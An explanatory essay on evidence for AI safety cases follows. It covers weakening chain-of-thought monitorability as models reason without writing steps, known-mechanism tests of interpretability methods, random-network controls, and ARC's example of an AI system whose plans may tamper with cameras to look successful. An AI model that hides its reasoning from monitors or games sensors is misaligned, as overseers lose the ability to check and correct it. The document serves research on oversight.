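AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The institute had expected some of this. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) described in *Loss of Oversight* how the foundations of oversight were likely to erode without intervention. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some properties had weakened faster than the institute expected.

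OpenAI looked for the causes and found that models reason better without written steps when their *perplexity* is lower. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives the actual next tokens probabilities p₁, …, p_N, its perplexity is

exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ log pᵢ )

For instance, if a model gives one token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, its perplexity over the two is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lowering perplexity is the main aim of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers can therefore get more unwritten reasoning without aiming for it, because it comes with the general improvement they are already working towards.

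draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence that the two go together and called on all the leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models. The post argues that lowering perplexity reliably increases the ability to work without written reasoning. A correlation between models can't fully establish that, since newer models also differ in size, data and design. But it would be a surprising coincidence if the trend reversed just as safety cases came to depend on it.

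OpenAI also found that some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. One candidate is a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers several times before producing each token, so it can take more steps without writing them out. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra uses a new technique that may make its reasoning less transparent. draganover describes the technique as looping. OpenAI disputes the report, according to Mills. The company accepts that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, but says this was not intentional.

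A model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out in ordinary use, and may rely on what it writes. Its text would then remain informative because of the model's habits, which further training could change, and no longer because of a limit on what it can do. OpenAI calls the ability to reason without writing an imperfect proxy for how well people can monitor a model, but it expects written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

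A developer could still build a safety case on this kind of measurement. Suppose experts estimate that a skilled person would need three hours to work out the simplest plan for some harm. If a model can do only 6 minutes' worth of reasoning without writing, the plan requires 30 times as much reasoning as the model can do. If it can do 40 minutes' worth, the plan requires only 4.5 times as much, and the developer would have to repeat the measurement for every new model. The three-hour estimate is also based on the simplest plan the experts could think of. If another plan takes half an hour, the safety case holds for the first model only by luck and fails for the second.

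## Tests with a known answer, and what would justify the inference

A developer who cites evidence from inside a model in a safety case needs to know how often the method that produced it gets the mechanism wrong. Nobody can check this on a large language model, because nobody knows its mechanism. Researchers therefore test whether a method finds the mechanism in *known-mechanism models*, networks whose mechanism they built in or otherwise established beforehand. The studies that locked abilities behind a password tested elicitation in much the same way.

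### Compiling a program into weights

The most direct way to plant a mechanism is to write it as a program and translate the program into a transformer's weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that does this. One of the paper's programs sorts a list of different numbers. For each number, it counts how many others are smaller, which gives the number's place in the sorted list, and then moves the number there. For the list 30, 10, 20, the counts are 2, 0 and 1, so 30 goes third, 10 first and 20 second. The compiled transformer counts in one attention layer and one MLP layer, then moves the numbers in a second attention layer.

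Unlike trained networks, compiled networks have mostly zero weights, and each variable has dimensions that no other variable uses. To make them more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a matrix that squeezes the variables into fewer dimensions, and left the other weights unchanged. The training penalised differences from the original network in every layer's output as well as in the final answer. The compressed sorting network was almost always right, yet the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles). The original encoded each target place as a list with a single 1 in it, so that place 2 was 0, 0, 1, but the compressed network seems to have used one number instead.

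Both networks count and then move, so the planted algorithm probably survived at that level of description. But after even this small amount of training, the compiler's labels no longer described the encoding, so scoring against them would have penalized a method that correctly found a single number.

### Training a network to follow an algorithm

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained networks to use a chosen mechanism, so that the weights would look like those of an ordinary network. Their method relies on a form of activation patching called an *interchange intervention*, which Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) explain with the task of adding three numbers. Suppose an algorithm adds a and b, then adds c. For 1, 2, 3, the first step gives 3 and the answer is 6. For 4, 5, 9, the first step gives 9. If someone runs the algorithm on 1, 2, 3 but replaces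 the first step's result with 9, the answer becomes 9 + 3 = 12. A network that follows the algorithm should also answer 12 when a researcher makes the matching swap in its activations.

*Interchange intervention training*, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, turns this test into a training objective. Researchers assign each step of the algorithm to a part of the network, make many swaps, and adjust the weights until the network's outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's. But this training never swaps activations in the parts with no assigned step, so those parts can still influence the answer. Gupta and colleagues found that they often did. Their stricter version also swaps activations in the unassigned parts and penalises any change in the answer.

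Gupta and colleagues used this method to make 86 small transformers. Of these, 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit from GPT-2 small. In the models they checked most closely, mean ablation affected the answer only if the ablated part belonged to the planted circuit. Zero ablation of some parts outside the circuit also affected the answer. They say this may be because zero ablation is unreliable, or because the planted circuits do not describe the models entirely accurately.

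Anders and Garriga-Alonso suggest how a planted circuit could differ from what the model actually does. The strict training disturbs one unassigned part at a time, so two such parts could serve as backups for each other, with a later layer filtering out whichever one gave an odd signal. Their version disturbs each unassigned part with 50% probability, so it often disturbs several at once. They didn't show that such backups had formed.

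Gupta and colleagues then ran five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the models and scored how well each method ranked the circuit's true edges above the rest. ACDC beat a method that gives every node an on-off switch. A randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison had rated the two about equal, but it mostly scored them against circuits that people had found by hand, which may have been wrong.

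Another method, edge attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate the effect of each swap without making it. Its simple form did poorly, but a version that averages the gradients over several intermediate points was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. With only 16 models, the comparison could easily have missed a modest difference, so Gupta and colleagues go too far in concluding that this version is as good as ACDC. The planting may also have affected the ranking. Gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because training had continued until the scores were perfect, and small gradients would handicap methods that rely on them.

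### Known units in a language model

Each of those networks does one small task, but for *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on children's stories. Each of its MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, but for every token the layer keeps only the eight most active and sets the rest to zero. The layer's output is therefore exactly the sum of eight *value vectors*, each of which is an active neuron's output weights multiplied by that neuron's activation. The researchers know these vectors, so they can check whether a method finds them.

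They compared a transcoder for one layer with a *sparse autoencoder*, which is similar but receives the layer's output instead of its input and learns to reproduce it. Both had 8,192 features, with eight active at a time. For each true value vector, the researchers found the most similar vector that the method had learned, then averaged these similarities:

| Learned vectors | Average cosine similarity to the true ones |
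|---|---|
| Transcoder, output weights | 0.709 |
| Sparse autoencoder, output weights | 0.465 |
| Sparse autoencoder, input weights | 0.410 |

The layer's outputs have 256 dimensions, and 8,192 random directions there would score about 0.24, so both methods did better than chance. But a similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45°, which is only a rough match.

The sparse autoencoder's low score is surprising. The method assumes that the layer's output is a sum of a few vectors from a fixed list, which is exactly true here, and it had enough features to hold the full list. The transcoder may have had an advantage because its form was identical to the layer's. But when both methods were limited to four active features, which removed that advantage, the transcoder still scored 0.661 and the sparse autoencoder 0.378.

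This score doesn't penalise a method for inventing features that match no neuron. It also compares vectors within a single layer, so it can't reveal errors like the one in which a cross-layer transcoder turned a two-step computation into a table. Korznikov and colleagues know the model's units, but they don't know what algorithm it uses to continue a story.

### From planted mechanisms to large models

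A method that fails on a planted mechanism will probably fail on a large model too. Success is much weaker evidence that the method will work on a large model, and Lindner and colleagues call such tests "a minimum bar". Someone could write the planted algorithms as short programs, whereas Li, Guo and Andreas found trained transformers using an algorithm the researchers had never seen proposed. A language model also uses the same parts for many tasks. When Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate their sparse layer, each neuron in the ordinary layer mixed signals from roughly 150 neurons in the sparse one.

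The strict training creates another difference, because it is meant to remove any influence on the answer from outside the circuit, including backup routes. A method could therefore recover every planted circuit and still miss the backup heads in GPT-2.

### Dead salmon and random networks

Tests with planted mechanisms measure how often a method finds what is there, but researchers also need to know how often it finds something that isn't. In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis without correcting for the number of comparisons. They found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. If an analysis tests 60,000 places and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, about 60 will seem to respond.

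In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) collected similar results from AI research, where many methods have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They also gave film reviews to a randomly initialised copy of BERT, an early language model from Google, and found that a probe on its activations could predict better than chance whether a review was positive. Unlike in the salmon study, the signal is real. Different words produce different activations even in a random network, so the probe can learn from its own training examples that "awful" goes with bad reviews. It would be a mistake to conclude from the probe's success that the network had worked out the sentiment.

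Their remedy is to run the same method on copies of the network with randomised weights. If B is the number of copies, then

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

A small p means random networks rarely do as well. The researchers used 20 copies, so a trained network had to beat all of them to reach p = 1/21, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one copy did as well, p would be 2/21, or about 0.10.

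Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing on film reviews, but no layer passed this test. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. For place locations, a small Pythia model clearly beat its random copies by the final layers. With so few copies, the test can miss real differences, so the result on film reviews doesn't show that BERT had learned nothing about sentiment.

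Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network a very low bar. A model that adds in full and a model that reads only last digits would both pass. They therefore want researchers to test an explanation against specific rivals and report how uncertain the choice is. To do this, researchers must state which questions the explanation must answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure error. If several explanations then tie for the lowest error, as the many circuits in one tiny network did, researchers can't choose between them by collecting more data of the same kind.

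Interventions need controls as well. An interchange test relies on a translation between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Denis Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that if the translation can be any function, one can match any network to any algorithm, because the translation itself performs the computation. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) guards against this by allowing only linear translations and counting only the effect beyond that of a random set of directions. It also tests whether the directions still work on a different type of material from that used to find them, which would not be expected if they merely fit the original material.

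### A subspace that corrects answers without holding the truth

An intervention can work even when the researcher is wrong about what it changed. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment*, an ICML 2026 machine-learning paper, examined how three language models judge whether a piece of arithmetic is correct. The researchers used Distributed Alignment Search, another method from Geiger and colleagues, which looks for a *subspace*, a set of directions in the activations, such that swapping only that part between two prompts changes the answer as a hypothesis predicts. They found a subspace where this swap could turn wrong judgements into right ones, but that result alone doesn't show that the subspace held the model's knowledge of whether the arithmetic was true.

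They then trained two probes to read the subspace and tested them on new samples. The probe for the model's own judgement was always right, while the probe for the truth did no better than chance. So the subspace holds the verdict the model is about to give. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 347 + 586 = 933. Changing the verdict in the subspace to "true" would correct the mistake, but the same change would also make the model accept 347 + 586 = 934.

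We can distinguish these two readings only by looking at cases where the model is wrong. If the model had been right on 95% of the new samples, a probe that detected its verdict would also have matched the truth 95% of the time. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, their answers improved, but not through the subspace.

The right answer could still be elsewhere in a model's activations. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that probes could often recover the first digit of the correct sum even when the model got it wrong. The probes don't seem to have been doing the addition themselves, because then they should have succeeded wherever they could read the two numbers, and they succeeded only in deeper layers. But the paper does not conclude that the models hold a clean representation of the correct answer.

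### Observation, intervention and counterfactual

In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) propose matching each claim to the kind of evidence behind it. They use three levels from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, and illustrate them with a model that refuses some requests:

| Evidence | Example | What it supports | What it does not support |
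|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | A probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations | Refusal is readable at this layer | This layer computes the refusal |
| Intervention | Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Changes here affect refusal under the conditions of the test | This is the only refusal mechanism, or it will work against new attacks |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt where the model complied, a particular change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked on that prompt | The change would work on other prompts |

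Observing a model can be a poor guide to what an intervention on it will do. In tests with known concepts, *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that sparse autoencoders and probes separated the concepts well by correlation, but this did not predict whether researchers could change one concept without affecting the others. In another experiment, a model counted the days between two dates. Removing the directions that a probe used to read the dates changed the model's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, while removing a different set, found by Distributed Alignment Search, reduced it to zero.

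Joshi and colleagues also rated 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that about half could suggest more than the evidence supports. The rating depends heavily on how readers understand verbs such as "encodes", and they accept that some of this wording may be convention.

They treat the claim "without this part, the model would have answered differently on this prompt" as a counterfactual, and consider counterfactuals largely unverifiable in practice. This seems too pessimistic for neural networks. A researcher can run a network twice on the same prompt, with and without a particular change, whereas a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. Deciding which change to make is harder, given the problems with ablation and backup heads. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) tries to keep altered activations closer to normal ones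 with a training penalty.

### A real event or a tampered sensor

A single model can also contain two mechanisms that produce the same output on different inputs. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explains why this matters. Suppose an AI system predicts what cameras will show after each possible action, and its developers choose the action with the best-looking prediction. The cameras might show smiling people because the people are happy or because someone has tampered with the cameras. If tampering is easier than making people happy, a search for good-looking predictions may well choose an action that tampers with the cameras.

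ARC compares this to Fermat's test for prime numbers. To test n, one picks a smaller number a and checks whether aⁿ leaves a remainder of a when divided by n. Every prime passes. With a = 2, the number 13 passes because 2¹³ = 8,192 leaves a remainder of 2, and 15 fails because 2¹⁵ = 32,768 leaves 8. But 561 passes for every a even though it equals 3 × 11 × 17, because subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560.

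Such numbers, called Carmichael numbers, are so rare that the test is very reliable on random numbers, but a search can still find them. Suppose someone searches for a prime whose digits add up to 12, using Fermat's test to recognise primes. Every number with that digit sum is divisible by 3, so no such prime exists, and the search can return only composite numbers that pass the test, such as 561.

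A better test for primes checks an intermediate step. If 561 were prime, 1 and 560 would be the only remainders whose squares leave 1 when divided by 561. But 2¹⁴⁰ leaves a remainder of 67, and 67² = 4,489 leaves 1, so 561 is not prime.

ARC hoped that, similarly, an efficient procedure can always tell which of two sufficiently distinct mechanisms produced a given output, and it knew of no clear counterexample. Still, the author gave only about a 20% chance that some version of this claim is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering, partly because it would be a remarkable fact about computation in general. Another reason is that people knew Fermat's test long before anyone found an efficient test without its false positives. A model might likewise learn to predict camera images without any easy way to learn the difference between happiness and tampering.

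If no efficient procedure exists, neither interpretability tools nor rewarding a model for honest answers can produce one. ARC's alternatives include making sensors so robust that fooling them is harder than doing the intended task.

### When two inputs always match

An explanation can pass interchange tests and still be wrong if the test inputs are not varied enough. Consider a network that receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1. It copies x₁ to an intermediate value m, copies m to the output, and ignores x₂. Suppose the only test inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and someone proposes that the network copies x₂ to m. This explanation predicts both outputs correctly. It also passes an interchange test on m, because setting m to 1 makes the output 1 whether m was copied from x₁ or x₂. The mistake shows up only on inputs where x₁ and x₂ differ. On (1, 0), for example, the explanation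 predicts 0 but the network outputs 1.

One response is that an explanation may hold for a narrow range of inputs if it states that range, here x₁ = x₂. The explanation would then predict every output correctly but still be wrong about which input the network uses. No finite set of test inputs can fully rule out such errors, because one can always construct a network that fits the explanation on all of them and departs from it elsewhere. Researchers can at least separately vary things that usually go together. The pronoun circuits found by pruning failed because the sentences lacked this variation and always paired a man with a woman. The sensor problem is similar, with happy people and good camera images in place of x₁ and x₂, except that people may be unable to recognise a case where the two differ.

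### A worked test

Suppose a model always adds three one-digit numbers, a, b and c, correctly. It might add a and b first and then c (*left-first*), or b and c first and then a (*right-first*). Both mechanisms give the same answer to every question.

A researcher uses one set of prompts to find a place in the network where a probe can read a + b. To check whether the model uses what the probe reads, the researcher then runs the model on a, b and c, but replaces the activations there with those from a run on three other numbers, a′, b′ and c′. The answer should become a′ + b′ + c if the place holds the subtotal a + b, or a + b′ + c′ if it holds b + c. The place might also hold the finished sum, or the model might not use the activations there at all.

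| Model reads | Activations come from | Left-first | Right-first | Finished sum | Not used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 6 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 6 |

The swap from 4, 5, 6 can't separate the two rivals, because their predictions are equal whenever a′ − a = c′ − c, and here both differences are 3. If a and c were the same in every prompt, the predictions would always be equal, and no swap at this place could tell the rivals apart.

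The researcher therefore picks 200 new pairs of prompts for which all four predictions differ. Before running them, she writes down where the swap will be made, the left-first prediction and a pass mark of 90%. As a control, she also swaps a random set of directions, of the same size as the original set, which should rarely change the answer.

Suppose the left-first prediction is right for 188 of the 200 pairs, the right-first prediction is right for none, and the control changes three answers. This would be good evidence that the model adds a and b first and uses the result, at least for sums like these. The model might also calculate b + c separately, either without using it or as a backup. Because this model never makes mistakes, the test can't distinguish the true value of a + b from the model's estimate of it.

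Suppose that only 110 pairs give the left-first answer and 85 give the original sum. The prediction has failed, even though left-first is still the most common result. The model may have a second route to the answer that doesn't pass through this place. To find out, the researcher would have to look for that route, write down a new prediction about it, and test it on pairs not used in the search.
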